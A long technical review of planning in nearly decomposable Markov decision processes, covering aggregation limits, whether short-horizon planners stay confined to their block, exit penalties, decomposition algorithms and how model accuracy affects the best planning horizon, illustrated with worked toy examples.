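The weights are the ones Simon and Ando used to build their aggregate system, but now they depend on what the agent does. Let *V_I* be the best discounted average reward per step from a start in block *I*. In the limit these values satisfy one equation per block:

$$V_I=\max_a\left\{\bar r_I(a)+\frac1\kappa\sum_{J\ne I}q_{IJ}(a)\,(V_J-V_I)\right\}$$

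The sum distinguishes this from planning for block *I* alone. It adds the gain or loss from changing blocks, weighted by how often the local policy leads to a change. Dividing by κ gives the sum more weight when the planner's discount rate is low compared with the speed of the links.

In one example, a frog can rest or roam. The north pond has an east pad, which yields 1 fly a day, and a west pad, which yields 0.8. A resting frog jumps from one pad to the other with probability 0.05 a day, and a roaming frog does so with probability 0.45. Of these two pads, the wind reaches only the west one, from which it carries the frog to the south pond with probability 0.001 a day. The south pond has a single pad that yields 1.2 flies a day, and the wind carries the frog back from there with probability 0.0001 a day.

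If the frog rests on the east pad and roams on the west, it spends 90 per cent of its days in the north pond on the east pad. It catches 0.98 flies a day there and leaves with an average probability of 0.0001. If it does the opposite, it spends 90 per cent of those days on the west pad, catches 0.82 flies and leaves nine times as often. The two remaining policies split the days evenly and never do better than both of these. For a start in the north pond, the limit problem gives these values:

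| Horizon 1/ρ | Mostly east (flies per day) | Mostly west (flies per day) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 0.982 | 0.851 |
| 1,000 days | 0.998 | 0.991 |
| 10,000 days | 1.053 | 1.131 |
| Long-run average | 1.090 | 1.162 |

The best policy changes when ρ is 0.9 times δ, at a horizon of about 1,100 days. A planner that models only the north pond chooses the east pad at every horizon, because the flies are there. With a horizon of 10,000 days, it earns about 7 per cent less than it could.

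Weaker wind does not remove the loss if the horizon lengthens in proportion. If the links are a thousand times weaker and the horizon a thousand times longer, κ is unchanged, and so are the equations and the best policy. A designer who wants a planner to safely ignore the outside therefore has to limit the product of the planner's horizon and the coupling, not just one of them.

### How accurate the limit is

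For any fixed policy, the true values differ from the limit problem's values by an error of order δ, and so do the best achievable values. In the frog example, solving the full three-state problem with a horizon of 10,000 days gives the same results for both policies to within 0.0001 flies per day.

Abbad and El bahja also prove that a single deterministic policy is optimal for every sufficiently small δ and for the limit problem. The number of deterministic policies is finite, and the value of each is a ratio of two polynomials in δ. Two different ratios of this kind can cross only finitely many times, so the ranking of policies stops changing once δ is small enough. Like Simon and Ando's theorem, this argument doesn't establish how small δ must be.

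The constant in the error depends on the worst-mixing policy, and one extra action can make it much larger. Suppose the frog can also doze, and that while dozing it jumps with probability 0.0001 a day. If it dozes on both pads, each pad accounts for half of its internal pattern, and the limit formula gives 1.11 flies a day at a horizon of 10,000 days wherever the frog starts. The true figures are 1.06 from the east pad and 1.12 from the west. The frog can now stay on the sheltered pad for years, so its starting pad matters as much as its starting pond. Dozing makes no exit more likely, so the check of state–action pairs would still give δ = 0.001.

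A later paper, *Markov decision processes with weak and strong interaction*, extends the result to long-run average costs in continuous time. Its example is a factory with two machines, where the managers choose how much preventive maintenance to do. The first machine breaks down and returns to service much more often than the second, so the four states are grouped into two blocks according to whether the second machine is working. The limit problem has two equations instead of four, and its solution leads to a policy whose average cost is within order δ of the optimum. With ten blocks of 100 states each, the limit problem would have ten equations instead of 1,000.

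These savings are partly misleading, because each equation now contains a choice among whole local policies. A block with 100 states and two actions in each has 2¹⁰⁰ such policies, so the search within a block needs an algorithm that doesn't list them all. The final policy also still uses the full state. For example, the managers may want to set the maintenance rate based on the first machine's condition, even though the aggregate states omit it.

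*Nearly optimal control of singularly perturbed Markov decision processes in discrete time* proves a similar result, with a rate of convergence, for processes that move in steps. It covers discounted and average costs and allows for transient states, which belong to no block. Without the weak links, the process would eventually leave these states for good.

Costa and Dufour, in *Singular Control for Discounted Markov Decision Processes in a General State Space*, allow infinite sets of states and actions. They show that as δ goes to zero, the true values converge to those of the limit problem and the limit problem's best policy becomes optimal. The value of a transient state is an average of the block values, weighted by the probability that the process ends up in each block. Their assumptions make these probabilities the same for every policy, so an agent's actions may change how soon the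 process leaves a transient state but not which block it is likely to enter. The result therefore does not cover an agent that can choose which block to enter from a transient state.

### Why the blocks cannot be solved one at a time

The limit problem keeps part of the original theorem. Simon's second proposition was that in the long run a block depends on the others only through their aggregates. Similarly, the planner in one block needs only one number from each of the others. But that number is now a value, the reward the agent could expect after arriving in that block. It depends on what the agent would do there and in every block it might reach later, so a measurement of the block's current state, such as a room's temperature, would not provide it.

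*Decomposition and Parallel Processing Techniques for Two-Time Scale Controlled Markov Chains*, by Filar, Gondzio and colleagues, shows the same dependence for long-run average rewards. It formulates the limit problem as a linear program, an optimisation with a linear objective and linear constraints. The unknowns are the shares of time the process spends in each state taking each action. One set of constraints requires each state to gain and lose probability at equal rates through moves within its block. A much smaller set, with one constraint per block, requires the flows between blocks to balance.

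Only the small set and the requirement that the shares add up to one tie the blocks together. Without the small set, the program would assign all long-run time to whichever block yields the most. For the frog, this would give 1.2 flies a day, but the wind sometimes brings it back north, so the best it can average is 1.162. δ does not appear in either set because, here too, only the ratios of the weak links matter in the long run.

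Filar and colleagues then show that the problem does split into one problem per block if each planner receives corrected rewards. The correction adds to each action's reward the value of the crossings that action may cause. For the frog with a horizon of 10,000 days, the equivalent correction in the discounted problem is worth about 0.35 flies for each day on the west pad. This raises that pad's yield from 0.8 to about 1.15, more than the east pad's 1. A planner given only this number about the south pond will therefore choose correctly, but calculating the number requires taking the south pond into account.

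## Do a short-horizon planner's effects stay in its own domain?

The case for confining a short-horizon planner to one block conflates three claims. The forecasting claim is that a model of the block alone predicts well over the planner's *H* steps. The incentive claim is that a planner which counts only *H* steps gains little by acting through the weak links. The containment claim is that the planner's actions have little effect outside the block. People outside the block mostly care about the containment claim, and it doesn't follow from the other two.

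A small example shows the difference between them. Block 1 has one state, in which the planner chooses between two actions at every step. The safe action gives a reward of 1 and leads out of the block with probability 0.001. The risky action gives a reward of 1.05 and leads out with probability 0.005. Block 2 gives no reward, and the process returns from it with probability 0.001 per step whatever the planner does. The coupling δ is therefore 0.005, the exit probability of the risky action.

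If the planner always takes an action with exit probability *a*, its probability of being in block 1 after *t* steps is

$$p_t=\frac{0.001}{a+0.001}+\frac{a}{a+0.001}\,(1-a-0.001)^t$$

This is 1/2 + (1/2)·0.998*ᵗ* for the safe action and 1/6 + (5/6)·0.994*ᵗ* for the risky one. Multiplying by the reward and adding up the steps gives these expected totals:

| Steps | Always safe | Always risky |
|---|---|---|
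| 10 | 9.96 | 10.27 |
| 100 | 95.4 | 83.4 |
| 1,000 | 716 | 320 |
| Long-run average per step | 0.5 | 0.175 |

A model of block 1 alone, with no exits, predicts 10 for ten safe steps and 10.5 for ten risky ones. Both forecasts are within 2.3 per cent of the truth and rank the actions correctly for that span. The first part of Simon and Ando's theorem supports this claim, which holds provided that *H* is short compared with 1/δ, δ covers every action the planner might take, and the model is accurate inside the block. Over 1,000 steps, the same model predicts 1,050 for the risky action, more than three times the true figure.

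The incentive claim requires that nothing outside the domain be worth very much to the planner, as does the bound for a single plan. This condition doesn't come from the theorem, which has no rewards in it. The example meets the condition because block 2 gives no reward. If block 2 gave a reward of 100 per step, the planner would take the risky action mainly for the chance of leaving.

The theorem supports containment only for a while. During a single run of ten risky steps, the process leaves block 1 with a probability of 4.9 per cent. Over 1,000 steps the figure is 99.3 per cent, and the long-run half of the theorem describes this later period, when the block totals shift. The planner in the example has no motive to enter block 2 and loses reward whenever it does. It still ends up there five sixths of the time if it keeps taking the risky action, which it favours because the extra 0.05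 outweighs an exit that probably won't happen within its horizon.

### A planner that knows about the exits

One might blame the model. Suppose instead that the planner knows every probability in both blocks, including the way back, and only its horizon is short. Let *Dₙ* be the advantage of being in block 1 rather than block 2 with *n* steps left to count. With no steps left, *D*₀ is zero. When *n* + 1 steps remain, an exit costs *Dₙ*, so the planner compares

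$$1-0.001\,D_n\quad\text{with}\quad 1.05-0.005\,D_n$$

The risky action wins as long as *Dₙ* is below 0.05/0.004, which is 12.5. While it wins, the advantage grows according to

$$D_{n+1}=1.05+0.994\,D_n,\qquad\text{so}\qquad D_n=175\,(1-0.994^n)$$

This gives 12.19 for *n* = 12 and 13.17 for *n* = 13. A planner with a horizon of 13 steps has 12 left after its first move, so it takes the risky action. With a horizon of 14 it takes the safe one, as it does for every longer horizon because *Dₙ* keeps rising.

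An agent that replans at every step keeps making this same decision. Della Vecchia, Di Marco and Jean-Marie (2011) point out in *Illustrated review of convergence conditions of the value iteration algorithm* that such an agent follows a single fixed rule, which is to take the first step of the best *H*-step plan. With a horizon of 13, the agent always takes the risky action and averages 0.175 per step, while with a horizon of 14 it always takes the safe action and averages 0.5. What the agent plans can differ from what it does. With a horizon of 20, it plans seven safe steps followed by thirteen risky ones, but it never reaches the risky steps because it replans after each step.

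Fourteen steps is a short horizon here, since an exit takes 200 steps on average under the risky action and 1,000 under the safe one. The planner doesn't need to look that far ahead to change its choice, because it loses about 1 for each lost step and a loss of 12.5 is enough. So the example doesn't show that only very long horizons are safe. It does show that a planner with perfect information can still choose the action that empties its own block, even when its horizon is well past the range where exits are noticeable in its forecasts.

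Weaker links make this worse in one respect, because they lead planners with longer horizons to take the risky action. Dividing all three crossing probabilities by ten leaves the long-run averages at 0.175 and 0.5, since these depend only on ratios. But the risky action now adds only 0.0004 to the exit probability, so the planner has to foresee a loss of 125 before it declines, and it takes the risky action at every horizon up to 124. A replanner with a horizon of 20, which was safe in the original system, is now risky. The damage comes ten times more slowly, which may matter a great deal to somebody who can step in, but it still comes if nobody does.

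### How long a horizon is long enough?

In the example, one can find the number 14 by solving the problem, but general guarantees are much harder to obtain. In *Rolling horizon procedures in nonhomogeneous Markov decision processes*, Alden and Smith (1992) call this kind of repeated planning by far the most common procedure in practice. They bound its error with a coefficient that measures how much control present actions have over the future. For any fixed horizon, the error is smaller when present actions have less control.

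Nearly decomposable systems sit at the bad end of that scale. A version of the coefficient in the review by Della Vecchia and colleagues is the largest difference that the present state and action can make to the probability of any set of next states. Take one state in each of two blocks. From the first, the process is in the first block at the next step with probability at least 1 − δ, and from the second with probability at most δ. The coefficient is therefore at least 1 − 2δ. In the example it is 0.998, and the guaranteed limit on the long-run loss per step is

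$$\text{loss}\;\le\;\frac{2\times1.05}{1-0.998}\times0.998^H=1050\times0.998^H$$

Getting this below 0.01 requires a horizon of nearly 5,800 steps. The bound is correct but, for this system, hundreds of times too conservative. To rely on the figure of 14 instead, however, an analyst has to know the rewards and exit probabilities of each action, and something about what happens after an exit.

The number 0.998 is also the slow eigenvalue of the chain under the safe action. This match is expected, because *Discounting, Ergodicity and Convergence for Markov Decision Processes* shows that, apart from any discounting, the advantage of one state over another approaches its long-run value at a rate set by the second-largest eigenvalue of the best policy. In the example, *Dₙ* is 13 after 13 steps, 91 after 100 and 433 after 1,000, and its limit is 500. Slow movement between blocks keeps a local forecast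 good for a long time, but it also makes the long-run stakes slow to appear in a finite plan.

A longer horizon is not even always an improvement. In another example from Della Vecchia and colleagues, an agent in a waiting state earns 2 a step and can either stay or move on. Moving on leads to a cycle that pays 5 and 1 in turn, an average of 3. With two steps to count, the agent moves, because 2 + 5 beats 2 + 2. With three, it prefers to wait one step and then move, for 2 + 2 + 5, since moving at once would give 2 + 5 + 1. Next step it counts three steps again and waits again. Every odd horizon from three upwards leads to the same endless postponement, and every even one gets the agent out. (The review prints odd and even the other way round.)

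The cause is the strict alternation between 5 and 1. The review's remedy is to plan as though every move had a small chance of leaving the state unchanged. This keeps the optimal long-run policies the same, and some long enough horizon then works. The safe and risky actions don't need this change because both blocks already have a large chance of staying put. Still, before trusting a replanner's plan as a description of what it will do, one should rule out the possibility that it always intends to behave well a little later.

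### Putting a price on the exit

There is a way to repair the short-sighted planner without lengthening its horizon. One charges it for exits. To find the right charge, let *g* be the best long-run average reward and *D* the long-run advantage of being in block 1. Zurek and Chen (2024), in *Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Weakly Communicating and General Average Reward MDPs*, give the standard equation for problems in which the agent can always get back from wherever it goes. It requires the reward in each state, plus the expected change in advantage, to equal *g* when the agent acts optimally. Here it becomes

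$$g=\max\{\,1-0.001D,\;\;1.05-0.005D\,\},\qquad g=0.001D$$

The solution is *D* = 500 and *g* = 0.5. One can check this without the equation. An exit leads to an average of 1,000 steps in block 2, and in each step the agent forgoes the 0.5 it would earn over the long run, for a total of 500.

This *D* is the exit penalty. If a planner subtracts 500 times an action's exit probability from its reward, the safe action is worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and the risky one 1.05 − 2.5 = −1.45. A planner that looks one step ahead and knows nothing about block 2 then correctly chooses the safe action, however often it replans.

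Reinforcement learning uses the same device under other names. The price is a difference in bias, in the sense used in *Efficient Bias-Span-Constrained Exploration-Exploitation in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). *Goal-Space Planning with Subgoal Models* (2022) proves a counterpart for discounted rewards. If an agent's rewards are supplemented with the true optimal values of the states it moves between, one round of one-step calculations yields the optimal policy. The paper adds that having those values isn't realistic.

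The price has the same catch, because the number 500 comes from solving the long-run problem for both blocks. In *Planning with a Receding Horizon for Manipulation in Clutter* (2018), a study of robots that reach for objects on crowded surfaces, a robot with a horizon of zero acts entirely on its estimate of what each resulting situation is worth. Its foresight is all in that estimate, so its behaviour is optimal if the estimate is optimal. Likewise, a one-step planner with an exit price may be short-sighted as software, but the whole arrangement looks as far ahead as whoever set the price. If the price setter discounts at an interest rate ρ, the price in the example is 1/(ρ + 0.002), which is 83 for a horizon of 100 steps (ρ = 0.01) and 333 for a horizon of 1,000 (ρ = 0.001).

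In larger systems, the prices also have to be consistent with each other. Filar and colleagues use a master program to do this, which sets the prices and revises them based on the results from every block. The blocks therefore make their daily decisions separately, but coordinating those decisions still requires planning across all the blocks.

The price does not have to be very accurate in this example, since anything above 12.5 makes the one-step planner choose the safe action. A price setter who watched an agent that always took the risky action would put the price of an exit at only 175, because such an agent would soon have left block 1 again anyway, but that is still well above 12.5.

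The mistake to worry about is failing to see that exits lose reward at all, and the loss depends on facts about block 2. Suppose the process returned from there with probability 0.1 instead of 0.001. The correct penalty for an exit would be 10, and the risky action would be better in the long run, averaging 1.00 against 0.99. Nothing inside block 1 distinguishes this case from the original. A designer who set the penalty at 500 in both cases would lose 1 per cent of the reward when the return probability is 0.1, while one who set it at 10 in both would lose 65 per cent when it is 0.001. It therefore makes sense to err on the high side, though a high enough penalty may lead a planner to do nothing if it has that option.

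Larger differences in advantage between states are harder to learn from data. Zurek and Chen show that, for problems of a given size, the number of simulated transitions needed to find a nearly optimal policy grows in proportion to the largest such difference, which is 500 here. They assume a simulator that can start from any state, so the learner can study what happens in block 2 without having to reach it first.

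The price of 500 also covers only the planner's own losses. If each step the planner spends in block 2 causes someone else a loss of 1, including that loss raises the price to 1,000. Giving more weight to the planner's own long-run reward would not account for this loss, so a price meant to protect outsiders must include their losses directly.

### Exits with no way back

If the return probability is zero instead, the safe action earns an average total of 1,000 before the process leaves block 1 for good, and the risky action earns 210. But recalculating *Dₙ* shows that the planner still takes the risky action at horizons up to 13 and the safe one from 14 on. Over so few steps, a return probability of 0.001 has practically the same effect as zero. A planner that looks ten steps ahead therefore chooses the same action whether the exit is permanent or temporary, even if its model is perfect.

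The long-run average is zero for both actions, so it can't help the planner choose between them. It becomes informative when there is an alternative with no exits. Suppose the planner can also idle for a reward of 0.9 per step forever, while the safe action yields 1 per step until it eventually yields nothing. A replanner with an accurate model prefers idling only if its horizon is at least 106 steps.

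For such cases Zurek and Chen give a different equation, which maximizes only over actions that preserve the best attainable long-run average. An action with a 0.001 chance of a permanent drop from 0.9 to zero lowers the expected average to 0.8991. The equation therefore excludes that action, however large its immediate reward, instead of weighing the reward against the possible loss.

They also note that an agent learning by trial and error can become trapped in a set of poor states that it cannot leave. Before that, its record would contain no exits and would look excellent. How often an agent has left a block in the past is therefore of limited use in deciding how heavily to penalize an exit that can happen only once.

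Short horizons can also keep an agent from a worthwhile move, as with the frog that never crossed to the richer pond. In a similar example from Della Vecchia and colleagues, an agent receives a reward of 10 a step where it is, and can accept a reward of 1 for one step to move permanently to a place where the reward is slightly higher, say 10.01. A replanner moves only if its horizon is longer than 901 steps, though it gives up very little by staying. Each additional step of horizon raises the value of the plan by exactly 10, from the first step to the nine-hundredth, and then the best action changes. So a planner can't tell from steady short-run results that it has looked far enough.

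### A thousand confined planners

Exits add up across planners as they do across time. If 1,000 blocks each have a planner with a 1 per cent chance of an exit per period, the expected number of exits is ten per period, even though each planner would pass a test that tolerated a 1 per cent chance. If the planners act independently, the chance of a period without any exits is about 1 in 23,000.

The expected number is still ten if the planners are not independent, but the exits may be clustered. Copies of the same software that all react to one signal could produce no exits in 99 periods out of 100 and a thousand in the remaining one.

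The combined harm can also be greater than the sum of the separate harms. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) studies robots whose actions are harmless, or nearly so, one at a time but harmful together. In its main example, one warehouse robot can carry a large shelf through a narrow corridor without trouble, but several doing so at once block the way for people. Suppose that two are enough to block it, and that each robot is in the corridor with a large shelf 1 per cent of the time. If the robots move independently, ten of them will block the corridor 0.4 per cent of the time, and a thousand will block it practically always. No one could have predicted that from measurements of a single robot.

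The robots in this study closely fit the description of confined planners. Each robot's movements and task rewards depend only on its own state and actions, so it can plan its task alone. Only the side effects depend on what all the robots do. Rustagi and Saisubramanian therefore add a central monitor that estimates the joint penalty for side effects and divides it among the robots, which then replan separately with their individual penalties. Each robot's share depends on how much it could have lowered the joint penalty by changing something under its control, such as the size of its load.

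Suppose three robots are in the corridor, two carrying large shelves and one carrying a small box, with a joint penalty of 10 whenever at least two carry large shelves. Either of the first two could have brought the penalty to zero by carrying something small, but the third could not have reduced it. The formula divides the penalty into shares of 4, 4 and 2. The third robot's share is not zero because the formula gives every robot a minimum share to avoid division by zero and negative blame.

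In simulation and in experiments with two wheeled robots, the method reduced side effects by changing the plans of only some of the robots. It relies on a monitor that has a model of the side effects, by design or from human feedback, so here too somebody has to look beyond the individual domain. The first penalties are based only on what the robots were doing at the time. Robots that change their plans may meet in new combinations, so Rustagi and Saisubramanian train a model to extend the penalties to situations that haven't yet occurred.

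Their design could do only so much for the planner in block 1, because the robots consider side effects only among actions that are within a set allowance of the best action for the task. A one-step planner with an allowance below 0.05 would keep taking the risky action whatever the penalty. With an exit price, the planner instead subtracts the price from the reward, so a large enough price can override any task. Which approach is better depends on whether one trusts the task or the price more.

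### Plans that end

The best defence of confinement is to give up replanning. The planner would make one plan of *H* steps, carry it out and stop, and everything would be restored to its starting state before anyone used the planner again. The chance of an exit during the plan is at most about δ*H*, or 5 per cent for ten steps in the example, and no further risk accumulates after the plan ends.

Resetting the process to block 1 every ten steps changes which action is better. The risky action then averages 1.03 per step and the safe one 1.00. With resets, an exit lowers reward for at most the rest of a short plan, so the short-sighted choice is also the best one in the long run. Over 1,000 steps of risky behaviour, the process spends about 22 steps outside block 1, compared with 695 without resets.

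For this to work, the reset has to restore whatever the planner changed outside its block. Erasing the planner's memory and starting a new plan from the current state of the world doesn't do that. If changes to the world persist, a series of short-lived planners is hard to distinguish from the outside from one planner that never stops. Each new planner with a ten-step horizon starts in block 1 and takes the risky action as its predecessor did, and after many such planners the average is 0.175 again.

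A reset also cannot undo a permanent exit. A hundred separate ten-step plans, each with a 4.9 per cent chance of a permanent exit, have a 99.3 per cent chance of producing at least one, the same as 1,000 steps in a row. With permanent exits, the relevant quantity is δ times the total number of steps that all planners will ever take. To keep the chance of any exit below 1 per cent, planners can take only two steps in total with the risky action, or ten with the safe one.

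Planners with a known stopping point also have an incentive to take risks before they reach it. With one step left, nothing after the last reward counts, so the planner takes the risky action whatever its horizon. In a one-off plan of 20 steps, it takes the safe action for seven steps and the risky one for thirteen, which makes the chance of an exit 7 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for safe actions throughout. Replanning with the same horizon would have kept it safe at every step. A designer who chooses one-off plans therefore has to keep them short or remove the risky action. A penalty on exits remains useful in the final steps, when future rewards no longer give the planner a reason to avoid them.

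## What do planning algorithms pass between weakly coupled parts?

A planner can work inside one block if it is given the value of leaving it, but someone has to look beyond the block to set that value. Computer scientists met the same difficulty when they tried to split planning problems that were too big to solve whole. In their algorithms, a local planner doesn't need a model of the other parts, but it does need a few numbers that summarise what those parts are worth.

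### A policy for every exit value

Parr (1998), in *Flexible Decomposition Algorithms for Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Problems*, calls two parts of a problem weakly coupled if few states connect them. For example, an office has one door to a corridor, the corridor has a few junctions, and the building has a few doors to the street. The definition doesn't depend on how likely the agent is to go through a door, so the links may be strong in Simon and Ando's sense.

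Parr's method starts by dividing the states into regions, such as rooms. The exits of a region are the states outside it that the agent can reach in one step. Their values depend on the rest of the problem, so they are still unknown at this stage. But under any fixed policy, the value of a state inside the region is a linear function of the exit values. That value is the discounted reward the agent expects before it leaves, plus the sum of the exit values, each weighted by how likely and how soon the agent is to leave through that exit.

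Take the safe action (reward 1, exit probability 0.001) and the risky one (1.05 and 0.005) from block 1. Let the discount factor γ = 1/(1 + ρ) be 0.99, and let *w* be the value of arriving in block 2. Then

$$V_{\text{safe}}=91.0+0.090\,w,\qquad V_{\text{risky}}=70.2+0.331\,w$$

The safe policy is better if *w* is below about 86, and the risky one is better above that. *w* is about 8 if the process returns from block 2 with probability 0.001 per step, and about 91 if it returns with probability 0.1. A planner confined to block 1 can compute both policies without any information about block 2, but it can't choose between them without *w*.

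Larger regions have too many policies to list. One could lay a grid over all combinations of exit values and store the best policy for each grid point. With *d* exits, values between *V*min and *V*max and a tolerance of ε, this takes

$$\left(\frac{V_{\max}-V_{\min}}{\varepsilon}\right)^d$$

policies. Parr's main algorithm stores far fewer. It begins with the policy that is best when every exit has the lowest possible value. It then uses linear programs to find the exit values at which the stored policies do worst, adds the best policy for those values, and repeats until the worst error is at most ε. The error here is the most an agent could gain by changing its action for one step and then returning to the stored policy.

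Parr tested this on a room with 25 states and two exits, where one move in five goes in the wrong direction. For exit values between 0 and 20, the grid needs 4 million policies at a tolerance of 0.01 and 400 million at 0.001. The search found the same 22 policies at both tolerances. The agent needs more than one policy per exit because the best route depends on how much better one exit is than the other. If the difference is large, the agent stays close to the walls to avoid accidentally leaving through the wrong exit.

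A third exit would multiply the size of the coarser grid by 2,000. Each check in the search avoids that growth and takes polynomial time, but Parr had no proof that the number of stored policies always stays small.

The last step combines the regions in a smaller decision problem that contains only the exit states. Each action in this problem is a stored policy, followed until the next exit. If every region's collection is accurate to within ε, the combined plan is within ε/(1 − γ) of the optimum. For the room, with γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.001, this bound is 0.02.

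The coupling δ does not appear in this guarantee. A frog that is certain to swim between two ponds causes no difficulty if there is only one crossing point. But in the four-state chain with a coupling of 0.001, where the Simon–Ando theorem worked well, every state is an exit of the other block, so the reduced problem still has all four states. When fast mixing gives all the states of a neighbouring block nearly the same value, one number per neighbour is enough even if there are many exits, as in the limit control problem.

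### Preparing in advance or on request

Parr calls this complete decoupling, because the planner finishes each region's policies before connecting the regions and never has to revise them. When that would take too many policies, he proposes partial decoupling. The planner starts with a rough collection of policies, solves the combined problem, and sends estimates of the exit values back to each region. A region needs a new policy only if its stored ones are not good enough for those estimates.

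One can check this without computing the new policy. The best achievable value is a convex function of the exit values, so between two known points it never lies above the straight line joining them. In block 1, the best value is 91.0 at *w* = 0 and 103.3 at *w* = 100, so it can't exceed 97.2 at *w* = 50. The safe policy achieves 95.5 there, so a new policy could add at most 1.7.

*Compositional Value Iteration with Pareto Caching* (Watanabe, van der Vegt and colleagues, 2024) uses the same idea to calculate the highest probability of reaching a target state. In its example, one policy leaves a component by its two exits with probabilities 0.2 and 0.7, and another with probabilities 0.6 and 0.2. If the chances of reaching the target from those exits are 0.8 and 0.3, the second policy has the higher probability of reaching it, 0.54 against 0.37, but if they are 0.2 and 0.7, the first does,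 0.53 against 0.26. The algorithm stores upper and lower bounds from earlier calculations and recalculates only when the gap between them is too wide.

If the algorithm stops, its answer is within the chosen tolerance, but there is no proof that it always stops. One version solved a model with about 660 million states in 273 seconds, while the standard method ran out of memory. On many other problems, looking up the stored bounds took more time than it saved. An older method, much like complete decoupling, works out every trade-off in advance and is in practice limited to components with at most three exits.

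### Planners that pay each other

An agent in a building is in only one room at a time, so the rooms' state counts add, and ten rooms with ten states each have 100 states in total. In other systems the parts all run at once and their state counts multiply, so ten machines with ten states each have 10 billion joint states.

Guestrin and Gordon (2002), in *Distributed Planning in Hierarchical Factored MDPs*, handle both cases. They cite Simon's claim that many complex systems are nearly decomposable, and take an engine as their example. Fuel injection, engine control and speed control each have their own planner, and neighbouring planners share a few variables, such as engine power. The planners form a tree and exchange two kinds of message:

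- Reports go up the tree. They give the expected reward of the plans a planner has considered, and how often each plan sets the shared variables to each possible value.
- Prices go down the tree. They transfer reward between neighbours, so that one planner gains exactly what the other pays when a shared variable has a particular value.

Each planner solves its own problem with the adjusted rewards and reports its new plan, which may change the prices. This repeats until the plans and prices stop changing.

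Guestrin and Gordon work through an example with two planners. The first controls a switch *x* and gets a reward of −3 for each step *x* is on. The second gets a reward of 10 for each step *y* is on, but it can turn *y* on only if *x* was on in the previous step. The discount factor is 0.9.

Without payments, the first planner keeps *x* off, while the second plans on *x* being on. The algorithm then sets a large payment for turning *x* on, which reverses their plans. The first now turns *x* on, but the payment is too high for the second to plan on it. The payment then settles at 9, the present value of 10 one step later. The first planner turns *x* on for a net gain of 6, the second turns *y* on, and together they earn 7 per step. Any payment between 3 and 9 would have led both planners to this outcome.

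These planners are strongly linked, since *y* depends entirely on *x*, but the method works because they share only one variable. It uses a separate price for each combination of values of the shared variables, so two planners sharing ten on–off variables would need 1,024 prices.

Guestrin and Gordon prove that the exchange ends after finitely many rounds. It produces the plan a central planner would get by approximating the value of the whole system as a sum of local values. This plan is optimal in the example, where the true value is such a sum, but it is not always optimal.

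Chen and Peng (2025) showed in *Multi-agent Markov Entanglement* that, for a fixed policy, such a sum is exact for all local rewards if and only if the joint transition matrix is a weighted combination of matrices for independent parts, with weights that add up to one. The parts may still influence each other. For example, if a taxi platform assigns each order to one of two drivers by tossing a coin, one driver works only when the other doesn't, but their values still add up exactly.

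For other systems, let *E* be the distance from the true matrix to the nearest one of this kind. Chen and Peng's bound on the error is 4*E*/ρ, as a share of the largest possible discounted reward. With *E* = 0.001, the bound is 4 per cent at an interest rate of 10 per cent per step, and 40 per cent at a rate of 1 per cent. As with the coupling δ, a given departure from independence matters more to a planner that looks further ahead. The bound applies to one policy at a time, and *E* may change when the planners change their policies.

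### Why scarce data favours short horizons

The planners discussed so far have accurate models of their own parts. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) studied planners that learn a model from data and then treat it as correct. They found that such a planner may do better if it plans over a shorter horizon than its real objective requires, even when computing time is no concern.

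The proposed explanation is overfitting. A planner that counts only the immediate reward ignores the transition probabilities, so errors in them can't mislead it. As the horizon grows, more policies can be optimal under some set of transition probabilities, and the planner has more ways to choose one that looks best only because of errors in its model. With ten states and two actions, there are 1,024 policies. Only one can be optimal for a planner that counts just the next reward (barring ties), but at least 256 can be optimal when the horizon is long enough.

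Let *h* = 1/(1 − γ) be the planner's horizon and *h*\* the horizon of the true objective. Suppose the planner knows the rewards, which lie between 0 and *R*, and has observed the result of each action in each state *n* times. With probability at least 1 − *p*,

$$\text{loss}\;\le\;R\left[(h^*-h)+2h^2\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2SA\,N_h}{p}}\,\right]$$

Here *S* and *A* are the numbers of states and actions, and *N_h* is the number of policies that could be optimal at horizon *h*. The first term is the loss from planning over a shorter horizon. The second is the loss from an inaccurate model, which rises with the horizon and falls with more data.

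The bound's numerical values are of little use. For ten states, two actions, *h*\* = 100 and 95 per cent confidence, it favours a horizon of ten only after about 11,000 observations of each action in each state. Even then, it allows a loss of 95 out of a possible 100.

The effect also appeared in experiments with much less data. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random decision problems with ten states and a true discount factor of 0.99. The planners learned from 5 to 50 random runs of ten steps each. On average, the best discount factor for planning stayed below about 0.65, which corresponds to a horizon of less than three steps, and rose as the data increased.

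The same pattern appeared in a tree-search program that simulates possible futures in the RockSample benchmark. An intermediate search depth was always best, and the best depth increased as the number of simulations rose from 5,000 to 100,000. The planner can also choose its horizon from the data. It learns its model from two thirds of the observations, tests each horizon on the rest, and repeats this with a different third held back. This method performed nearly as well as the best fixed horizon at every amount of data.

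Later work on learned models is consistent with this. *POMRL* (2022) found that the best planning horizon lengthens with more data or better prior knowledge. On four control tasks in *HaM-World* (2026), a planner that replans at every step did best with horizons of 6 to 14 steps. On three of those tasks, it did 9 to 86 per cent worse at 20 steps than at its default setting.

This is a separate argument for short horizons, and it doesn't carry over easily to nearly decomposable systems. In the random problems, every action can lead to half of all the states, so a poor choice has few lasting effects. In a nearly decomposable system, exits from a block are rare but their effects last. A planner that tries the risky action 200 times has a 37 per cent chance of never seeing an exit, in which case it will choose that action at every horizon. If it does see exits, a longer horizon gives them more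 weight, so whatever the data, looking further ahead can only move this planner towards the safe action.

A bound that takes the structure of the problem into account gives a better idea of what is at stake. Jiang, Singh and Tewari (2016), in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, assume an accurate model and use two properties of it. The first, *a*, is the largest difference that the choice of action can make to the probability of any set of next states. The second, κ, is the largest difference in value between two states at the planner's own horizon. With γ\* for the true discount factor, the bound is

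$$\text{loss}\;\le\;\frac{a\,\kappa}{1-\gamma^*(1-a)}\cdot\frac{h^*-h}{h}$$

For the safe and risky actions, *a* is 0.004. With a horizon of 10, κ is about 10 and the planner always takes the risky action. If the true horizon is 100, the planner loses 19.3 out of a possible 91.7. The structural bound on this loss is 25.7, while the first term of the 2015 bound alone is 94.5. The weak link makes *a* small, but the long true horizon offsets its effect on the loss.

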